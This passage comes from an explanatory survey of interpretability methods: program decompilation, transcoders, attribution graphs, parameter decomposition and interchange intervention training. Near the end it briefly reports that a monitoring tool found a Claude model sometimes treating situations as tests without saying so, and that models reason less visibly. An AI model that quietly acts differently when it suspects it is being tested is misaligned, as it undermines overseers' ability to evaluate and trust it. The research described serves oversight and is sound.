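The programs can also reveal a change of mechanism that is not visible in the network's outputs. One network learned to copy strings of numbers in which no adjacent pair repeats, though single numbers can. At step 3,300 of training, it compared the two most recent tokens with the list in two separate `select` operations. By the end of training, it used a single variable with an entry for every possible triple of tokens, but its performance was about the same.

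### Does failure mean there is no simple program?

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the transformers rather than to the method. They think networks that don't generalise probably rely on tangled heuristics, so there is no short program to extract. Their experiments give this some direct support, because most of the networks that had failed needed a large share of their connections to reach a 90% match, even with the original layer normalisation kept.

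However, five networks could not be decompiled even though they generalised, because linearising their layer normalisation changed their behaviour too much. One of the five had learned to check brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. Depth three is unlikely to be the only one of these without a simple solution, so this network more likely uses layer normalisation in a way that D-RASP cannot express. Theory does predict failure for one of the other four languages, because C-RASP cannot express it.

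The test is also harder for networks that don't generalise, because a program has to match the network at all lengths up to 150, including those where the network's answers are wrong and perhaps erratic. Huang and colleagues checked this on six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 and poor at the longest lengths. When they required a match only up to length 50, three became decompilable. A simple procedure can therefore describe these three on the inputs they could handle, though it can't explain what goes wrong on longer ones. For the other three, linearising layer normalisation still brought the match close to zero.

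Generalisation and decompilability are even less closely linked across networks trained from different random starting weights. Of ten networks trained on the three interleaved strings, none generalised but two could be decompiled. Of ten trained to copy strings without repeated pairs, all generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

As with description length, the result depends on the language chosen for the program. A machine with two states can decide parity. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) notes that transformers can express simple machines for all the finite-state languages it tests but generalise only on some of them, in line with what C-RASP can express. A successful decompilation is therefore good evidence that a network contains a short program, while a failed one shows only that this search found no short D-RASP program for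 the lengths tested.

All of these networks were small, and each learned a single formal task. They also used GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most current language models no longer use. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, but they expect that parts of one might, since real models contain the two-step mechanism of the copying program. Researchers who study larger models more often replace individual parts with readable substitutes, such as transcoders in place of MLP layers.

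Researchers can also design a network so that extraction is easy. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, built a "Discrete Transformer" whose residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP normally reads only two numbers. The choices of what to copy and read gradually become all-or-nothing during training. The researchers then test whether a head always copies from a fixed number of places back, or always picks the largest or smallest value in a window. For each MLP, they search for a formula that fits its inputs and outputs, such as 2u₁ + u₂, and assemble the results into Python code. The method performed about as well as an earlier one for recurrent networks and also handled tasks with continuous values, but it cannot decompile a transformer already trained in the ordinary way.

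## Replacing or decomposing the parts of a network

The decompiled programs came from networks with at most four layers, and even then the full translation could be 16 million lines long. For larger language models, researchers usually keep the network's overall layout and try to make its parts readable. Some train a substitute for each MLP layer. Others split the original weights into small pieces that add up to the network.

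### Transcoders

MLP layers are hard to interpret because recognisable features tend to be spread over many units. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that each of those units applies its own non-linear function, so a circuit that follows a feature through an MLP can become unmanageably large. They propose replacing the MLP with a transcoder, a wider MLP that learns to produce the same outputs from the same inputs with only a few units active at a time.

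If x is what the MLP reads from the residual stream at one position in the text, the transcoder computes

a = f(E x)

ŷ = D a

The encoder E calculates how strongly each feature is present, and f sets weak values to zero. Each column of the decoder D is the vector that one feature adds to the output, so ŷ is a sum of contributions from the active features. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the MLP's real output y, plus a penalty for active features. A transcoder does the layer's calculation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only describes the activations at one point.

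Networks often strengthen the same feature over several layers in a row, and separate transcoders then represent it several times. To avoid this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the stream at one layer but can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction for layer ℓ is therefore

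ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ),

where a(k) are the features that read at layer k. An ordinary, per-layer transcoder has only the last term, as *CLT-Forge* (2026) notes. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer language model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial one. Around a hundred features are active for each token.

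### The replacement model and its error terms

Replacing every MLP with its reconstruction, while leaving attention unchanged, gives a replacement model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer network, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the network's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy prompts by choosing ones that the network got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may well be higher. One reason for the mismatches is that errors build up. Each part of the transcoder learned from the original network's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations distorted by earlier errors.

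A replacement model that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors that layer normalisation divides by. Keep both fixed from now on.
2. At each layer and position, subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the MLP's real output. The difference, ε = y − ŷ, is the error term.
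3. Add the error terms back as constants.

On this prompt, the local replacement model matches the network's activations and outputs exactly, however bad the transcoder is, because the error terms make up the difference. If an MLP's output is 10 and the transcoder gives 7, the error term is 3. If the transcoder gives −50, the error term is 60 and the total is still 10. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features are right. The size of the error terms is more informative, and so are the effects of changing a feature. If a feature contributes 4 of the 7, the local model predicts that removing it will lower the output to 6, and researchers can check this in the real network.

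The readable part of a circuit can depend heavily on error terms that nobody has interpreted. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes earlier circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. The circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would mean full recovery of the network's behaviour. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the network.

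### Attribution graphs

With attention and normalisation fixed, the features of a local replacement model affect one another linearly. An attribution graph can therefore show how the features active on one prompt combine to produce the output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output scores. An edge's strength is its source's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. If a feature has incoming edges of 3, 1 and −0.5, its total before the cutoff f is 3.5.

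A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes that most influence the output, which typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows one path that works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and another that estimates the sum as roughly 92. Together they give 95. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of selected features in the real network. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, which keeps the tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. Across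 their examples, most interventions had roughly the effects the graphs predicted.

The graphs include information that attention moves between positions, but they don't explain why it is moved, because the attention patterns are fixed. The interventions also kept these patterns fixed, so they couldn't reveal effects that come from changing where the network attends. Several other groups have since built their own versions of the method, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, reports that they reproduced many of the original findings.

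### A good copy of each layer, or a good copy of the network?

Researchers evaluate transcoders both layer by layer and across the whole model. For each layer, they compare the transcoder's output ŷ with the original output y, usually by the share of variance left unexplained. This is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a copy no better than always giving the average of y. For the whole model, they swap in all the transcoders and compare the final outputs with the original model's, by counting matching tokens or measuring KL divergence. Small errors at each layer can add up to a large error in the final output, but even a large error in one layer may do no harm if later layers don't respond to it.

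*DifFRACT* (2026) gives figures for both levels in FLUX.1, an image generator. Its 32 transcoders had normalised errors of 0.04 to 0.30 for the parts that process the image and 0.001 to 0.011 for those that process the text prompt. With all 32 swapped in and no error terms, the generator produced recognisably the same, but not identical, images on 512 prompts. This result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 50%, because an image can change slightly all over and still look the same, whereas a next token either matches or doesn't.

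*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that reconstruction error and KL divergence favour different methods. It compared transcoders for the language model Gemma 3 4B with a cruder substitute, which keeps the most active units (neurons) of each MLP and sets the rest to zero. Alone, the pruned neurons did badly on both measures, with a reconstruction error above 1. Adding a trained linear correction to each layer's output brought their KL divergence below the transcoders', though their reconstruction error was still much higher. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little influence on the network's answers. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, which standard transcoder training doesn't do, so the comparison favours the neurons.

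### Are the features just neurons?

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They compared the directions each feature reads from and writes to with those of every neuron in the layer. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if both directions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.) In 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up a substantial share of the active features in late layers, often around half, but were much rarer in early layers.

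This matters because researchers adopted transcoders on the assumption that neurons are too muddled to interpret. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, neuron features are also the transcoder features that most reliably reflect the network. They respond to small changes in the input much as the MLP does, while the other features mostly don't, and they tend to reappear when the transcoder is retrained from different starting weights. In the smallest transcoder of one series, with 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features had a close match in a second training run. There is also some support for the other features, since in the largest transcoder, with a million features, 22,000 had a match and only 10,500 of these were neuron features.

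Transcoders still do better on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then looked at the text that activated them most. The feature responded to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but less so across their whole range. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models.

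### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

A cross-layer transcoder can also reproduce every layer perfectly and still give the wrong account of how the network works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a network that its designers wired by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four units:

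e = max(0, a − b − 1)

f = max(0, b − a − 1)

g = max(0, c − d − 1)

h = max(0, d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer has a single unit,

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The network therefore needs two steps, and the second uses only the results of the first.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The resulting circuit suggests that the answer doesn't depend on e, f, g or h, but cutting the connection between the layers breaks the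 real network. A per-layer transcoder recovered both steps, because only its second-layer features could produce the second layer's output.

The penalty for active features encourages such shortcuts. In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors. A feature that writes with strength 1 to four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2, while four separate features, each writing with strength 1 to one layer, have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes to more layers than when new features activate in later layers. The researchers suggested penalizing each layer's decoder separately, or letting features write only to the next few layers, but hadn't tested either change. A reader who tried separate penalties on a Qwen 3 model saw little effect on how active features were spread across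 layers.

Real language models show signs of the same problem. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions. Gemma 2 2B can continue the standard MIT software licence, which grants the right to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. The cross-layer graph suggests that the model simply memorised the word "sell". The per-layer graph has a group of features for words related to selling and another for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features also responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing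 them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented licence. These results suggest that general grammar plays a part.

Nobody knows the true mechanism in this case, so the cross-layer account could be right. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes its evidence from language models as preliminary. Per-layer transcoders are not always faithful either, as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows with a small network that computes absolute values.

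### Splitting the weights

All transcoders replace the network's calculation with one of a different form, so it is hard to tell which weights a feature corresponds to, or how to change the weights to get a particular effect. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece computes how far its input points along one direction, v, and outputs that amount along another direction, u.

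Suppose a tiny version of the loan network has a matrix W that takes in an applicant's income and number of missed payments, and passes two values on to the next layer. It could split as follows:

| | From income | From missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| First output of W | 2 | −1 |
| Second output of W | 0 | 1 |
| First output of piece A | 2 | 0 |
| Second output of piece A | 0 | 0 |
| First output of piece B | 0 | −1 |
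| Second output of piece B | 0 | 1 |

Piece A responds only to income and piece B only to missed payments. For an applicant with an income of 3 and no missed payments, the outputs are 6 and 0, and deleting piece B makes no difference. With two missed payments, the outputs are 4 and 2, and both pieces matter. A matrix can be split in countless ways, so Bushnaq and colleagues look for one that meets four requirements:

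- *Parameter faithfulness.* The pieces add up to the network's weights.
- *Minimality.* As few pieces as possible matter for any one input.
- *Mechanistic faithfulness.* The pieces that matter are enough to produce the output, whichever of the other pieces are also present.
- *Simplicity.* Each piece does as little as possible.

The method trains a second network to give every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. A piece can then take any strength from g to 1, so a piece with importance 1 must stay at full strength, while one with importance 0 can be removed entirely. If the importances are right, any permitted choice of strengths should hardly change the network's output.

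### Choosing what to remove

Deleting all the unimportant pieces at once and comparing the outputs would be simpler, but this test can fail when pieces cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output score and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so the test could label both unimportant, even though deleting either one alone changes the score by 5. A reader of the decomposition would then miss two mechanisms that the network uses.

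As with circuits, there are too many combinations to check, so an earlier method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), draws the strengths at random. Random draws rarely find the worst case. Suppose that, of 100 unimportant pieces, half raise a score by 1 and half lower it by 1. Deleting each piece with 50% probability usually changes the score by less than 10, because most of the effects cancel, but deleting only the 50 that raise it lowers the score by 50.

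The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the most damaging choice of strengths, adjusting them step by step to increase the KL divergence from the network's normal output. The decomposition must then improve until even this choice does little damage.

Varying the unimportant pieces also keeps VPD from replacing one general piece with many narrow ones, as transcoders with large dictionaries tend to do with features. If VPD split a mechanism into ten near-copies and marked only one as important for each input, the test would also switch on some of the other nine. The combined output would then be too large and point in the wrong direction.

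Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in output when strengths are chosen to do damage | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in output when strengths are random | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Importance minimality | Every importance above zero | Minimality |
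| Frequency minimality | Pieces that matter for many tokens | Simplicity |
| Size of the remainder | The part of the weights that the pieces leave out | Parameter faithfulness |

Whatever the pieces leave out goes into a remainder, so the pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the original matrix. The remainder has importance 0 by definition, so the network should also work without it.

The frequency term encourages splitting a piece that serves two functions. Ignoring a common factor, the penalty for a piece with importance 1 on n tokens in a batch is n × log₂(1 + n). A piece that matters for 14 tokens has a penalty of 54.7, whereas two pieces that matter for 7 tokens each have a combined penalty of 42. The importance term alone would penalize both arrangements equally. Bushnaq and colleagues motivate the logarithm with information theory, much as for description length, but are not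 confident that this is the best choice. In some decompositions, they also found signs that single pieces still served two unrelated functions.

### What the decomposition of a language model found

SPD had worked on toy networks and on one layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They split the other 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used. On average, 205 pieces had an importance above zero for each token.

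To see how well the pieces reproduce the network, the researchers measured the loss on new text. They also compared each result with the point in the original network's training at which it had the same loss:

| Version of the network | Loss | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
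| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last version uses about 2% of the active pieces for each token. Its loss is 0.23 higher than the original's, so it gives the correct next token about 20% less probability on average. This is a large gap by the standards of training, although few researchers report the comparison. One earlier study replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder and recovered 10%.

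The adversarial results are weaker. When the search for damaging strengths ran for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. The decomposition therefore satisfies mechanistic faithfulness only against fairly limited searches. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that it is "clearly not at all robust" to 160 steps or more, though they don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable. The requirement is also stricter than necessary, because the test removes rank-one pieces separately, while a real mechanism may consist of several that can only safely be removed together.

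### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for the same network and used each kind to replace all four MLP layers. For a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than either kind of transcoder, whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or the total number of parameters involved.

But VPD trains on the network's final output, while standard transcoders train on the output of each layer. When the researchers gave both methods the same objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison. It kept its advantage only on objectives it hadn't trained on, where it still did reasonably well, whereas the transcoders overfitted to their own objectives.

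To compare how readable the parts are, the researchers showed a language model several passages that activated the same part and one that didn't, and asked it to pick out the odd one. The model did about as well with VPD pieces as with standard transcoder features, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. VPD was also less prone to splitting. It still used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces when the number available increased eightfold, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size.

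### Attention to the previous token

VPD can decompose attention as well as MLPs, so it can address why the network attends where it does, a question that attribution graphs leave open. An attention layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own attention pattern. This network's second layer has a "previous-token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one.

VPD splits the matrices that produce queries and keys, so each attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of pieces, one from each matrix. This let the researchers check how each pair's contribution varies with the distance between the query and key positions.

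One pair stood out, with a query piece that mattered for 96.7% of tokens and a key piece that mattered for 99.8%. Their joint contribution was strongest at short distances and appeared in several heads, not just the one with the clearest pattern. When the researchers removed query pieces one at a time, only removing this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution from the scores had the same effect in every head that normally attended strongly to recent tokens. The mechanism behind this behaviour is therefore spread across heads, and a circuit made of whole heads would have divided it in the wrong places.

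Because the pieces are part of the weights, researchers can also use them to edit the network. In the loan example, subtracting piece B from W would delete it and leave a network that works as before on applicants with no missed payments. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues used their understanding of the pieces to rewrite by hand the part of the language model involved in predicting emotions. It is still unknown whether VPD would work as well on networks thousands of times larger.

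### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would focus on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

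Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate incidents of models behaving badly, and a concern that what models write will reveal less about how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey concedes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier.

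*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Training rewards close reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, so researchers have to check the descriptions by other means. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for deployed models on tools of this kind, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

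## Training a network to follow a given rule or causal model

The simplest way for the bank to impose the two-question rule on its network is to penalise the network during training whenever its answer differs from the rule's. This makes the outputs agree but doesn't constrain how the network computes them. To make it follow the rule's steps as well, researchers have to intervene on its inner values during training.

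### Staying close to a simple model's answers

Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data*, used an output penalty to predict whether patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would die within five years of diagnosis. They first fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to just two features: the patient's age and the blood level of an enzyme called LDH. They then trained a neural network on 18 features to minimise

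average prediction error + α × average KL divergence from the logistic regression,

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the penalty, the network classified 68.9% of the test patients correctly, compared with 69.7% for the logistic regression and up to 72.1% for a penalised network. There were only 122 test patients, so these figures correspond to 84, 85 and 88 correct predictions, and the 72.1% was the best result from several penalty strengths. The penalty had a clearer effect on which features the network relied on. An antibody fragment had been the most influential, followed by age and LDH, but at every penalty strength age came first and LDH second.

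A second penalty worked less well. Doctors sort myeloma patients into three stages, and in this dataset the shares who died within five years were 16%, 55% and 70%, respectively. The penalty was the squared difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average for their stage. Accuracy mostly fell as the penalty's strength increased. Almost three-quarters of the patients were in the middle stage, so the penalty pushed the network towards giving most people the same prediction. At high strengths, age dropped from the second most influential feature to between ninth and twelfth, although it was one of the two features in the more successful auxiliary model.

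An older method, tree regularisation, trains a network so that some small decision tree can imitate it, without specifying the tree in advance. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) fitted a tree to the network's current answers and penalised the tree's average path length, which is the average number of questions needed per input. If 70 of 100 applicants need one question and 30 need three, the average is 1.6. Counting the tree's nodes instead would penalise a complicated branch equally whether it handled many applicants or only a few.

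Training requires knowing how a small change in each weight would change the penalty, and fitting a tree doesn't provide this information. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a small second network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. They trained it on sets of weights from earlier in training and random sets of weights, each paired with the path length of the tree fitted to it.

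They tested the method on data from hospital patients with sepsis, data from HIV patients, and speech recordings. For sepsis, with trees that used 2 to 10 questions per prediction on average, the method raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.1 over standard penalties on the size of the weights. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The trees' predictions matched those of their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples.

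Agreement between tree and network was lowest, at 81%, for predicting deaths in hospital. A sepsis specialist who read a tree for that task noticed that it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk of death. Because the tree and network disagreed so often, the network may not make this odd prediction.

*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) notes that the second network probably makes training slow and hard to tune. A single tree is also often too crude, so *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) divided the input space into several regions in advance and used a separate tree for each. A bank, for example, might have one tree for mortgages and another for car loans.

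### Interchange intervention training

These penalties compare only outputs. In 2022, Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training, which also penalises a network when a swap of inner values has the wrong effect:

1. Choose a causal model and assign a group of the network's units to each of its inner variables.
2. Pick a base input and a source input, and make the matching swap in both the causal model and the network.
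3. Treat the causal model's output as the correct answer, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the error.

Let N(b) be the network's ordinary output on input b. As before, N(b; L ← s) is its output when location L has its activations from s, and C(b; S ← s) is the causal model's output after the matching swap. Together with ordinary training, the loss is

Σ error(N(b), correct answer for b) + λ Σ error(N(b; L ← s), C(b; S ← s)),

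where λ sets the weight of the swaps. The first sum runs over inputs and the second over pairs of inputs. If the second sum is zero over all pairs, the causal model is an abstraction of the network.

The small true-or-false network from earlier shows how a training step works. It ran on (true, false), with its second unit set to the value it takes on (false, true). The answer should have been "true", but the units added up to 0.95, below the threshold of 1, so the score (the total minus 1) was −0.05.

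The standard loss for yes-or-no answers converts −0.05 into a 48.75% probability of "true". The correct probability is 100%, so the error is 0.5125. Each weight then moves in proportion to this error and to its influence on the score. A learning rate of 0.1 gives the new weights that Geiger and colleagues report:

| Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First input to first unit | 0.45 | 0.5012 |
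| Second input to second unit | 0.5 | 0.5512 |
| First unit to output | 1 | 1.0231 |
| Second unit to output | 1 | 1.0256 |
| Constant | −1 | −0.9488 |

The same swap now gives 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488, or about 0.13, so the network outputs "true". Interchange accuracy rises from 81.25% to 100%, and the network still answers all four ordinary inputs correctly.

The other two weights stay at 0.05 because the inputs they multiply were both zero in this run. Each unit therefore still depends slightly on the other input, but this no longer changes the outcome of any swap. The loss is still above zero, so a network can match its causal model on every swap before training has fully converged.

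Interchange intervention training adjusts the network to reduce this error, with the location of the swap fixed. Researchers can use the same error for extraction through distributed alignment search, which adjusts the directions to swap and leaves the network unchanged. The software library *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) supports both kinds of intervention.

### What the training achieved

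The first test used grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determined which of the others was the answer: 0 to 3 meant the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. Some digits never appeared in certain positions in the training images. For example, the top-right digit was never 1, 2 or 3. The network therefore had to apply what it had learned about a digit in one position to other positions.

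The causal model reads all four digits and then looks up the answer. Geiger and colleagues divided an early layer of an image network into quarters and assigned one digit to each. They compared several kinds of training:

| Training | Correct answers on test images | Interchange accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Also naming each digit from its quarter | 0% | 20.5% |
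| Ordinary, with extra images made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention training and naming each digit | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange intervention training, swaps within one position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Each of these networks got more than 99% of its training images right. Much of the success on test images came from swapping activations between positions, as the last row shows. In the successful runs, the researchers also copied activations from, for instance, the top left of one image to the bottom right of another, which taught the network that a 7 means the same thing in every position. Without these swaps, almost all of the benefit disappeared. Cutting and pasting the images themselves worked nearly as well, so the swaps inside the network added only about three points on this task.

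In the second task, a network had to turn a command and a map into a sequence of moves. The causal model finds the target's size, colour and shape, locates the target and computes its horizontal and vertical distance. On unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape, ordinary training produced the exact sequence 56% of the time, compared with 74% for interchange intervention training and 80% when the network also had to predict inner variables directly. On sequences of unfamiliar length, the same three methods reached only 6%, 10% and 26%.

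The third task followed up a 2021 extraction result, in which swaps had shown that BERT partly represents how matching phrases in two sentences relate. In 2022, the researchers trained BERT to represent this relation fully, and both its answers and its interchange accuracy became nearly perfect when they used layer 6 or later. Training a separate BERT on extra sentence pairs also made its answers perfect, but its interchange accuracy remained very low, which showed that it did not follow the causal model.

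Later work has used the method for other purposes. For example, *CAuSE* (2025) uses it to produce natural-language explanations of classifiers that are meant to match a classifier's inner decision process as well as its outputs.

### When the causal model is only roughly right

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) applies the method to predicting blood sugar after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes. Its causal model is a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for some preclinical trials. The simulator tracks 13 quantities, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver. The network has one module for each quantity, and the modules are connected as in the simulator.

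The simulator contains feedback loops. For example, insulin moves from the blood to the liver and back. The network makes its prediction in a single step, so Esponera and Cinà removed the terms that created loops. They then used the modified simulator to train the network on 160 virtual patients and test it on 30 others.

Interchange intervention training lowered the average error at 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after the meal. The mean squared error fell by 96 (mg/dL)² at 60 minutes and by 128 (mg/dL)² at 120 minutes. Results also varied less between training runs. But the ranges of results with and without the method overlapped, and Esponera and Cinà considered their sample too small to test for statistical significance.

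With the original simulator, none of the four network designs improved on every measure at all four times. The best network had squared errors of 1,340 at 60 minutes and 1,521 at 120 minutes. An earlier model that also used expert knowledge had lower errors of 509 and 1,207, but its developers tested it on only ten virtual patients.

The training can make a network follow a causal model but can't correct errors in it. Removing the feedback loops changed the blood sugar levels the simulator produced, and a network trained on the modified simulator learns those altered levels. All the patients were simulated, so the study doesn't show how well the predictions would work for real people.

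The swap error can be broken down by variable, so a developer can see which parts of the causal model the network has learned least well. The error was highest for glucose in the blood, in slowly adjusting tissues and under the skin. The equations for glucose in the blood and in slowly adjusting tissues are especially complicated, and glucose under the skin depends directly on glucose in the blood.

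### Penalising parts outside the circuit

Interchange intervention training has a gap, because it never swaps the parts of the network that have no counterpart in the causal model. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. The causal model has one variable, 3x, which the researchers assign to part A. After training, the network might contain

A = 3x

B = x

C = −x

output = A + B + C + 2.

B and C cancel out, so the network's output is correct on every ordinary input. Swapping A also gives the output that the causal model predicts. With a base of 2 and a source of 5, this is 15 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 17. But swapping B alone changes the output from 8 to 11, so the network depends on a part that the causal model leaves out.

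Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, closed this gap with strict interchange intervention training. It also swaps the parts outside the intended circuit and penalises the network if its answer changes. The loss becomes

task error + swap error + w × strictness error,

where the strictness error compares the network's output after such a swap with the correct answer for the base input. The researchers set w between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

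Gupta and colleagues used the method to make networks whose circuits are known in advance, so that other researchers can test circuit-finding methods on them. The tool Tracr can compile a RASP program into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of an ordinary network. They therefore trained new transformers to follow the compiled ones. Their collection, InterpBench, has 85 networks based on RASP programs and one based on a simplified circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence.

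On 16 tasks, both the ordinary and the strict method reached 100% interchange accuracy on validation data. Swapping parts outside the circuit often changed the answer in networks trained with the ordinary method, but rarely in those trained with the strict method.

Even the strict networks may not follow their circuits exactly. When Gupta and colleagues fixed the parts outside the circuit at their average values, the answers stayed the same, but setting those parts to zero (zero ablation) changed answers. This is probably because the strictness error allows an outside part to add the same amount to the output for every input, and zero ablation removes that amount. The researchers acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but add that many people in the field consider zero ablation unreliable.

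On InterpBench, ACDC, which searches for circuits by intervening on connections, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. (A gradient measures how much a small change in one number would change another.) Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had found the two methods about equally good. The gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because the networks had been trained until they made no errors on any of the swaps, so the result may not carry over to ordinary networks. A more careful gradient method performed about as well as ACDC despite the small gradients. All the InterpBench networks are small, and each carries out only one algorithm.

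### Routes around the prescribed concepts

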